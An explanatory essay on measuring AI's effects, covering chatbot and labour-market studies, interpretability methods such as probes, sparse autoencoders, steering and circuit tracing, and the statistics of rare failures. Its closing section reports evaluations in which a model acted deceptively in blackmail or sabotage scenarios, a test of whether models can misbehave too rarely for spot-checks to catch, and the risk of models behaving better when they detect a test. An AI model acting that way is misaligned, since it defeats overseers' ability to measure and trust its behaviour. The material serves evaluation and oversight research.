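Random assignment supports conclusions only about what was assigned, and readers of a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab could easily forget this. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

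People who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end of the study and spent less time with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. But the participants chose how long to chat. A person having a bad month may turn to the chatbot more often, which would produce the same pattern even if the chatbot had no effect.

Participants also became slightly less lonely on average over the four weeks. But everyone had a chatbot, so the change could have come from the season or the holidays, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. Measuring the overall effect requires a comparison group without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared participants who talked to Replika, a companion chatbot, with others who played word games.

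The OpenAI and MIT trial could fairly compare voice with text, and personal with open-ended conversation. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people who used either voice scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than people who used text for the same amount of time. Personal topics raised loneliness by 0.03 points compared with open-ended conversation. If there were no real effect, chance would produce differences this large in at most one trial in 50, but the main analysis made 16 such comparisons. The differences are also too small for most people to notice.

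Even the comparison of voice with text is flawed, because it compares people who spent equal time chatting. The assignment partly determined that time, since people chatted for 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Someone who typed to a chatbot for six minutes a day was keener than most text users, while six minutes was ordinary for the expressive voice. Matching people by time therefore brings back some of the differences that random assignment had removed.

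Still, the trial gives a reason to doubt tests that score a chatbot's replies for warmth. The text version gave more empathetic replies than either voice version and more often reminded people of the value of human company. A test of the replies alone would probably have ranked it first, but its users ended up no less lonely than people who used the voice versions.

### Comparing changes when nobody can flip a coin

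Researchers can't make half the occupations in a country go without AI, so economists often use difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change over time. For example, if the charity launches its chatbot in one city and not in another, researchers can compare how much outcomes change in each city.

| Tenants who recovered their deposits | Before the launch | After the launch | Change |
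|---|---|---|---|
| City with the chatbot | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| City without it | 44% | 50% | +6 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | 4 points |

After the launch, the city with the chatbot is 10 points ahead of the other city and 10 points above its own earlier level. Both comparisons exaggerate the chatbot's effect. The first includes the lead the city already had, and the second includes the effect of anything that raised recoveries in both cities, such as a new law on deposits. Subtracting the other city's 6-point rise from this city's 10-point rise removes both errors and leaves 4 points.

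The method assumes that without the chatbot, both cities would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can check this directly, but the charity can compare how the cities changed in earlier years. If the first city had already been improving faster than the second, it might have gained those 4 points anyway.

### Young workers

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from applying this arithmetic to records from ADP, an American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations using GPT-4's ratings of how far a language model could take over each occupation's tasks. Economists call the highest-ranked occupations "AI-exposed", which is a different sense of exposure from a count of miles or conversations.

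After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11 per cent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this as a 19 per cent shortfall (89 workers compared with 110, for every 100 in each group at the start). They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

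Task ratings could suggest which occupations to watch, but they couldn't have shown that a 23-year-old programmer would suffer and a 45-year-old would not, because that depends on whom employers decide to hire.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not as an estimate of what AI caused. The two groups of occupations had already been changing at different rates. Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that graduates began having trouble getting exposed jobs months before ChatGPT's launch. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic and were back at their earlier relative level by November 2022. If these occupations had only been returning to normal, the fall should have stopped there, but the gap widened by about 17 more points.

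Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, which Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) raise as another explanation in *Looking for the Ladder*. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, answer that rates don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other employment. Jobs sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and adjusting for this sensitivity barely changes the estimate.

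Adjusting for education matters much more. The most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 points behind the least exposed fifth, give or take about 7. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees reduces the gap to 9 points, give or take about 10, so it might be zero. It isn't clear which figure is better. The pandemic may have harmed graduates' education, in which case the adjustment removes a distortion that AI didn't cause. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

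The ADP sample also has too many large firms to represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP sample and 2 points in a national survey, where the estimate's interval included zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services.

The most direct objection comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared changes among chatbot users and non-users, and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's launch. They also found that early-career employment in exposed occupations fell, as in the United States, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not cut young staff more than other workplaces had.

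If AI were replacing young workers directly, the firms using it should have made the largest cuts. But the Danish records stop in December 2024, and the American gap has widened since. Firms that hadn't yet adopted AI might also have hired less because they expected to adopt it. In the American data, the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. The payroll study gives strong evidence that young people are finding fewer of these jobs at the firms it covers, but weaker evidence that AI is the reason.

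### Results for models already replaced

Companies release models faster than researchers can study their effects. The first METR trial, which found a 19 per cent slowdown, used tools from February to June 2025. By February 2026, METR thought it likely that AI was saving programmers more time than it had a year earlier, so the 19 per cent figure was probably out of date. By July 2026, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, had estimated that coding agents more than doubled the output of researchers at Anthropic. Kwa based this on the company's report that staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before 2025, and assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree, and no trial has tested the estimate.

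During the eight-week biology trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and participants received both. The results appeared six months after the trial ended.

Some findings outlast the models studied. People can misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and because this is partly a fact about people, there is good reason to time them with the next model too. Researchers can also keep measuring, as the Stanford lab that published the payroll study does by updating its indicators every month. The charity could keep giving one in ten new tenants the leaflet instead of the chatbot and recalculate the effect each quarter. Because small groups give wide margins of error, it would have to wait until it had enough tenants, and the company might have changed the model again by then.

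A trial can also lose its comparison group, especially as a technology spreads and people who don't use it become harder to find. Tenants who get the leaflet may ask ChatGPT about their deposits anyway, and the trial will then measure only the difference between two chatbots. METR ran into a similar problem when programmers wouldn't work without AI.

### Effects that trials miss

A four-week study is too short to show whether a chatbot's companionship changes how someone makes friends, or whether a lawyer who lets AI read contracts gradually loses the skill. Changes in hiring can take even longer to have their full effect. If firms hire fewer junior staff now, they may be short of experienced staff in ten years, but today's payroll records can't show that.

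Trials that assign individuals to groups also miss effects that spread from one person to another. If extra claims from the charity's chatbot doubled the wait at the small claims court, tenants given the leaflet would wait just as long as those given the chatbot, and the trial would show no effect on delays. To detect the change, researchers would have to assign whole cities to the chatbot or the leaflet and compare their courts. Few cities in a country would be both willing and similar enough, so the margin of error would be wide.

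An effect can also look too large when it spreads to the comparison group. Imagine 100 young people in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. AI eliminates ten of the exposed jobs, and all ten workers move to the other group. The groups now number 90 and 110, so difference-in-differences gives a gap of 20 points even though nobody is out of work. Something like this may have happened in the ADP records, where total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 per cent. The 19 per cent shortfall therefore can't be read as the share of young people AI has put out of work.

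Other experiments would be wrong to run, such as randomly assigning suicidal people to a chatbot that might encourage suicide. A trial with a few hundred participants would also usually miss such a rare failure. The biology trial needed approval from an ethics board, and advisers on biosecurity and national security decided whether its results were safe to publish. The researchers simplified some tasks, separated them from one another and supplied the equipment. They could therefore measure whether models help beginners with individual laboratory skills, but not whether a beginner working alone could obtain the materials and complete a dangerous project.

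## How do researchers look inside a language model?

A trial could show that the tenants' chatbot helps people recover their deposits, but not how the model arrives at its advice. Suppose the law on deposits changed in 2021, so that older tenancies follow different rules. The charity wants to know whether the model takes the age of the tenancy into account or mostly responds to how confident the tenant sounds. If the chatbot runs on an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, a researcher can investigate this by reading and changing the model's activations.

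For each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer updates this list twice by adding to its numbers. First, an attention step brings in information from other tokens. Then units called neurons process the token by itself. Each neuron computes a single number from the list, and the layer converts its neurons' numbers into amounts to add to the list. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 4,096 numbers in the list for each token and 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers. Researchers can record any of these numbers, and h below stands for the set they choose.

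### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from h. To build one for the age of the tenancy, the researcher might collect 2,000 messages from tenants and label each as describing an older or a newer tenancy. The researcher then runs the messages through the model and records h at the same layer for the last token of each. From h, the probe computes the probability that the tenancy is an older one:

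p = σ(w·h + b)

The vector w holds one weight for each number in h. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, sums the results and adds the constant b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the total into a probability. Training adjusts w and b so that these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, and the language model doesn't change.

Three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. If w = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and b = −1, a message with h = (2, −1, 0.5) gives:

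w·h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1, so p = σ(1) ≈ 0.73

Another message, with h = (0.2, 1, 1.5), gives a total of −1.7 and a probability of about 0.15.

A probe with 4,096 weights can match 2,000 random labels perfectly. Its accuracy on the training messages is therefore no evidence that it has found a real pattern, so researchers test it on new messages, ideally from a different source. If every older tenancy in the original collection was in London, the probe may have learned to detect the city rather than the tenancy's age.

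The blog Astral Codex Ten describes an even simpler version, in which researchers average a model's activations over many texts about cats and treat the result as the "cat" direction. This method has the same weakness, because the model may represent cats differently as pets, as a subject in biology and as a metaphor, and the researchers may have sampled texts of only one kind.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. The age of the tenancy might be easy to read at layer 20 but still have no influence on the advice. A probe also can't show how the model worked out the age, or find a property that nobody thought to label.

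### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that produces a list of candidate concepts without needing labelled examples. Researchers turned to it because individual neurons were hard to interpret. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten illustrates it with three neurons and three concepts:

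| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chair | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bread | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat and chair together | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each neuron here takes part in two concepts, so none has a meaning of its own. Three neurons form only three pairs, but 100 neurons form 4,950, so a large model would have room for an enormous number of concepts. The disadvantage is that concepts can interfere with each other. A later part of the model could detect bread by adding neurons 2 and 3, which gives 2 when the text mentions bread, but a text about a cat on a chair also gives 2. Such a code works only if few concepts are active at once, which is plausible because most passages are about a few things.

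The autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. Its encoder converts h into a much longer list of features, f, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_pre

W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, b_pre and b_enc are constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A common form of the training loss is:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

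The first part is the reconstruction error, which is large when the rebuilt activations differ from the originals. The second is a sparsity penalty, which rises with the total activity of the features. Researchers choose λ to set how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy.

Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild the activations with features that mean nothing. In the example, it could rebuild the cat activations (1, 1, 0) exactly, either from a single "cat" feature or from two features that each copy one neuron. If every feature's vector in the decoder has a length of 1, the penalty favours the "cat" feature because its value is about 1.4, while the other two features have values of 1 each, for a total of 2.

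Training produces features without names. A person or another model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label, such as "legal deadlines". The label has some support if it predicts which new passages will activate the feature. But the passages with the strongest activations can be misleading. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no obvious connection.

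The penalty can also split a concept awkwardly across several features. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used a method closely related to the autoencoder on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during", but no feature was active on all twelve. They also describe how a specific feature can take over part of a general one, so that the general feature represents something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". The autoencoder also never rebuilds h exactly, and nobody can label what it leaves out. Even a perfect list of features wouldn't explain how the model uses them.

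### Steering and activation patching

To find out what the model uses, researchers change its activations while it runs. Steering adds a vector v to them:

h′ = h + αv

The vector might be a probe's weights or the decoder's vector for one feature, and α sets how much of it to add. If the researcher takes the first tenant's h = (2, −1, 0.5) and subtracts the probe's weights (α = −1), the result is h′ = (0.5, −1.5, 1.5), and the probe's probability of an older tenancy falls from 0.73 to 0.08. Subtracting the probe's weights always lowers this probability, so the researcher learns something only by checking whether the chatbot now gives the advice for a newer tenancy.

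If the answer changes, the researcher has learned that the activations affect it, which the probe alone couldn't establish. Information about the age of the tenancy might have been in the activations only because tenants with older agreements write differently. Nobody can observe the same tenant both with and without the chatbot, but a researcher can run the same model on the same message with the same random seed, once with the activations changed and once without. Any difference between the two answers must come from the change.

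In activation patching, a researcher replaces some of a model's activations with activations from another run of the same model. For example, the researcher writes two messages asking for advice about a tenancy, identical except that the tenancy began in 2019 in one and 2024 in the other. While the model processes the 2024 message, the researcher replaces its activations at one layer and one token with those from the 2019 message. If the advice switches to the rules for older tenancies, the replacement activations carry information about the date that the answer depends on. The researcher can map where this information travels by repeating the test at other layers and tokens.

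Researchers can also use ablation, which removes information by setting activations to zero or to their average over many texts. The result can contradict what researchers would expect from a feature's label. Astral Codex Ten describes how Anthropic found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active when its model Claude Mythos took overly aggressive actions. When the company suppressed these features, the model became more aggressive, apparently because they had been helping it avoid risky actions.

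A change in the output can still be misleading. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will disrupt the model, so researchers compare the steering vector v with random vectors of the same length. Steering can also produce activations that no real message would, so it shows that v can influence the answer but not that it normally does. If removing part of the model has no effect, that part may still normally matter, because another part may have taken over its function. Even a clear result shows only where in the model an influence occurs, and doesn't explain the steps before and after it.

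### Circuit tracing

Patching requires a guess about where to look and what to swap. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to recover the whole chain of steps behind one answer, starting with fewer assumptions. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they gave the model "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continued with "Austin". The model would give the same answer whether it identified the state as Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or relied on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

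Researchers first train a transcoder, which, like a sparse autoencoder, balances reconstruction error against sparsity. It reads the residual stream and predicts what the neurons will add to it, whereas an autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives. Researchers can therefore substitute the transcoder for the neurons. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

On a smaller model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the substitute using their best transcoder matched the original model's most likely next token for only half of a varied set of prompts, excluding the easiest ones. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add corrections, called error nodes, for the differences between the substitute and the original. They also fix the attention steps at the values the original model computed. With these changes, the substitute gives exactly the same output as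 the original on that prompt.

With attention fixed, the direct influence of one feature on a later one is a multiplication:

influence = activation of the earlier feature × strength of the connection

If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it adds 2 to the "Austin" feature's input. A program calculates these influences for the whole prompt. There can be millions of them, so the program keeps only the features and connections that most affect the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features and error nodes while losing about a fifth of the behaviour they explain. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

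For the Dallas prompt, the graph contains a two-step route. The "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the "capital" features activate features that promote the names of capitals. Both lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use both the two-step route and a memorised shortcut.

The researchers computed the graph from the substitute model, so it was only a hypothesis about the original. They tested it by changing groups of features in the original model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had settled the labels and groups before they measured the results.

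| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | The group that promotes capitals weakens, but "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress the group that promotes capitals | The model continues with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last test is the most persuasive. The researchers took the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland and left "Dallas" in the test prompt. If the model had relied entirely on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, the swap shouldn't have produced the capital of California. The effects on other features are weaker evidence because the way researchers make the change guarantees some of them, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to effects on the model's output.

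The Dallas graph is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. Because the method fixes the attention steps, a graph can trace information from one token to another but can't show why the model moved it. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that responds to whatever follows "(B)". It left out the interesting step, which was how the model identified 1945 as correct.

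Error nodes leave another gap, because they influence features but the graph doesn't show what produces them. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a deliberately garbled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a model may give an answer because something has suppressed a feature for "can't answer". Finally, the substitute may compute the same output differently from the original model. It predicted the effects of a change fairly well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later.

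### Are neurons already interpretable?

If researchers could trace circuits through the neurons themselves, they would not need to train a transcoder or include error nodes for the neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the Dallas experiment this way on Llama 3.1 8B. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as linking a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering them.

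They also measured how many neurons the model needs to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, it should prefer "have" to "has". To test a proposed circuit, they set every neuron outside it to its average value and calculated how much of the preference survived:

faithfulness = (preference with the circuit alone − preference with everything averaged) ÷ (preference of the intact model − preference with everything averaged)

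Suppose the intact model favours the correct verb by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.8, and a model with everything averaged by 0. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.95. The researchers also ran the opposite test, averaging only the circuit, which should remove the preference if they haven't missed anything important. A circuit of about 200 neurons, out of more than 450,000 in the model, did almost perfectly on both tests and was about as small as the circuits built from autoencoder features. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used each layer's output, which mixes the values of its neurons. Circuits built from these outputs were about 100 times larger.

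In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay for the AI company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for most of the confusing neurons. He had helped to find some of the evidence that originally persuaded researchers of superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, had been easy to interpret. When he retrained the model with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, at least 99 per cent of them were.

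He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, so that one neuron responded to many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. If a shortage of neurons forced a network to combine unrelated concepts, the smallest versions should have been the most confusing, but they were not.

Cammarata thinks many neurons seem to have unrelated jobs because people see only the end of their development. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He examined neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90 per cent of these had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and he didn't yet understand 2 to 4 per cent.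 He acknowledges that the figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations a researcher includes.

Researchers can avoid some of that subjectivity by testing whether descriptions predict what neurons do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Another model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage, with 95 per cent accuracy. The comparison passages were random text, which made the task easier than telling similar topics apart. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that a replacement could repair. The researchers accept that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

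Tigges and colleagues also removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations from the model's "expert" neurons, which it uses selectively for different tokens. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent, so most of these activations seem to matter little. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has many more neurons.

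A person couldn't use an explanation with 286,000 parts, even if every part had a clear label. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons because they were explaining a choice between two forms of a verb, not the probability of every possible next word. The charity's question about tenancy dates is more like this narrower question. Clear neurons would therefore help researchers answer specific questions about a model, but they wouldn't make the whole model easy to understand.

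Part of the dispute comes from different definitions of a confusing neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" for two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems confusing if researchers look only at what activates it, but it has the same effect in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

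Superposition may also occur in one part of a model and not another. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, more than 450,000 neurons read from and write to a residual stream of only 4,096 numbers per token. If Linsefors is right, researchers may not need transcoders to replace the neurons, but sparse autoencoders would still be useful for separating concepts in the residual stream.

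### Natural language autoencoders

Whichever units researchers choose, they still have to work out what each one represents and combine the results into an explanation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) train a language model to describe activations directly in words. Since nobody has a set of correct descriptions to train it on, they train a second model to rebuild the activations from the description alone. If the rebuilt activations are accurate, the description must have preserved much of the information.

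The first model, the verbalizer, receives a vector of activations in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short text, z. The second, the reconstructor, reads z and produces a vector. Both learn from the same rebuilding error:

loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

Training adjusts the reconstructor's parameters to reduce the error. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activations, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that lead to the best reconstructions. Researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained. They divide the reconstructor's error by the error from always guessing the average vector, then subtract the result from 1. If the reconstructor's error is 0.3 and the error from guessing the average is 1, the score is 0.7. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

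This loss doesn't require the descriptions to make sense to a person. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4 before the main training. To check for a private code, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But Claude's summaries were guesses about what a model would be processing, and they may have introduced biases that nobody has measured.

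The researchers tested the method on a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 usually ends the second line with "rabbit". At the end of the first line, before the model began the second, the verbalizer's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the two resulting vectors as v in the steering formula. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and used "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

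The edited description contained the word "mouse", so steering might have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked the model for an odd number but noted in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference. The model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit hadn't mentioned odd numbers. However, the original result depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it reliably with the public version of the model.

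The verbalizer also generates false claims. When the model read a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often correct than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens. They could establish this only for claims about the text, which they could check. Researchers can't directly check a claim that the model suspects or intends something, so they have to test it in other ways, such as steering.

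A description also can't show which part of the activations led to it, or how the model combined information across its layers. The verbalizer is a language model that nobody fully understands, and it may infer things that the activations don't contain. A probe is much less able to do this because it only multiplies and adds.

But a probe detects only what researchers have chosen to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found it. They probably wouldn't have built a probe for that in advance. Descriptions take a lot of computation, though, at about 500 tokens for each activation vector, and reading every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. The charity could run a probe on every message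 from a tenant, but it would have to choose a few puzzling conversations for the verbalizer.

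## When does observed behaviour mislead an assessor?

Suppose the housing charity's lawyer reads 300 of the chatbot's answers and finds nothing wrong. The chatbot may still fail, but too rarely for a failure to appear in 300 answers. Tenants may start asking different questions next month, or the company may replace the model. If the lawyer wrote the questions, the model may also have detected the test and behaved better than usual.

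### Failures too rare to see

Suppose the chatbot gives a harmful answer in a share p of conversations, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that n conversations all go well is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that n clean results leave plausible, the assessor sets this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

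p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three says that if an assessor sees no failures in n answers, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n. If the rate were higher, the assessor would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. After 300 answers with no failures, the charity can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent are harmful. At 4,000 conversations a month, a 1 per cent rate would still mean 40 harmful answers.

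The ceiling on the failure rate matters more for a large service. After 10,000 clean tests, it is 0.03 per cent. If people hold a billion conversations a day with the system, up to about 300,000 could go wrong every day. The real number might be zero, but the assessor can't tell from the tests. To lower the ceiling to about three failures a day, the assessor would need a billion clean tests, as many as the conversations the service handles in a day.

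Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report published with that model, describes a much bigger test. Researchers gave the model about 52,000 prompts set in invented workplaces, where an AI could gain something by blackmail, sabotage or framing a user for a crime. The model acted deceptively twice in the roughly 26,000 trials without written reasoning and never in the 26,000 or so with it. For 26,000 trials with no deception, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 8,700. But the prompts came from a collection of handbuilt scenarios, so many must have resembled one another, and they provide less evidence than 26,000 independent trials would.

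Anthropic also considers a model that plants a security hole in one in a million pieces of code it writes. Ten thousand tests would have only a 1 per cent chance of catching it. To find out whether a model could deliberately misbehave this rarely, researchers told models how many times they would run and that testers would check a tenth of the runs. The models had to produce a certain word at least once, but never in a run that the testers checked. None managed it in simulations of more than 1,000 runs. This is good evidence that those models couldn't plan such a strategy, but it doesn't rule out an accidental flaw with a rare trigger, which requires no planning.

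### How many miles are enough?

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, applies the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars kill people no more often than that, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

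Companies can judge commoner events much sooner because the precision of an estimated rate depends on how many events they have counted, not on how many miles they have driven. If they count x events, the 95 per cent margin of error, as a share of the rate, is about:

1.96 ÷ √x

An estimate within 20 per cent of the true rate therefore takes about 96 events, whether they are deaths or dented bumpers. Applying both formulas to the human rates that Kalra and Paddock used gives these distances:

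| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no such event to show a rate no worse | Miles to estimate that rate within 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the distance in the first row. It reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. At its published rates, that means about 180 such crashes instead of about 1,020, a difference far too large to be chance. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction was 95 per cent, or about three crashes instead of 58.

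Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven enough to judge deaths separately. At the 2013 national rate, people driving that far would have caused only about three deaths, so even a record of no deaths would be only weak evidence that Waymo was safer.

The company chose the method, but the crash counts come from reports it must file with the federal regulator, and anyone can download the data. It adjusts the figures for human drivers to account for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police and for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

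An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also favours Waymo, although it covers fewer miles. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that IIHS studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that drivers must report to the police, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports only 64 such crashes in driverless operation across four cities, which is too few to say much about any one city.

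### When conditions change

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that the RAND calculation assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. But Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its software, and Waymo says that splitting them up would leave too little data for each version. It therefore relies on a separate safety assessment to decide whether a new version is ready, and uses the road record to check afterwards that such assessments work.

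A chatbot's failure rate can change even if nobody touches the model. Suppose the charity's chatbot gives bad advice in 1 per cent of ordinary conversations and 20 per cent of those about landlords who threaten to change the locks. The overall rate depends on how common each kind is:

overall rate = (share ordinary × 1%) + (share about lockouts × 20%)

If lockouts make up 0.5 per cent of conversations, the overall rate is about 1.1 per cent. If a wave of evictions raises their share to 10 per cent, the rate becomes 2.9 per cent. The lawyer's 300 answers would have given little warning of this increase, because on average only one or two of them would have concerned a lockout.

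A new tool creates a bigger gap in the evidence. If the charity lets the chatbot file court claims as well as explain how to file them, its two years of good advice include no examples of filing. The n in the rule of three is then zero, so the assessor can't set an upper limit on the error rate for filing. The charity can reason that a model which understands the rules will probably fill in the form correctly, but that relies on a judgement about the model's abilities rather than on observed behaviour.

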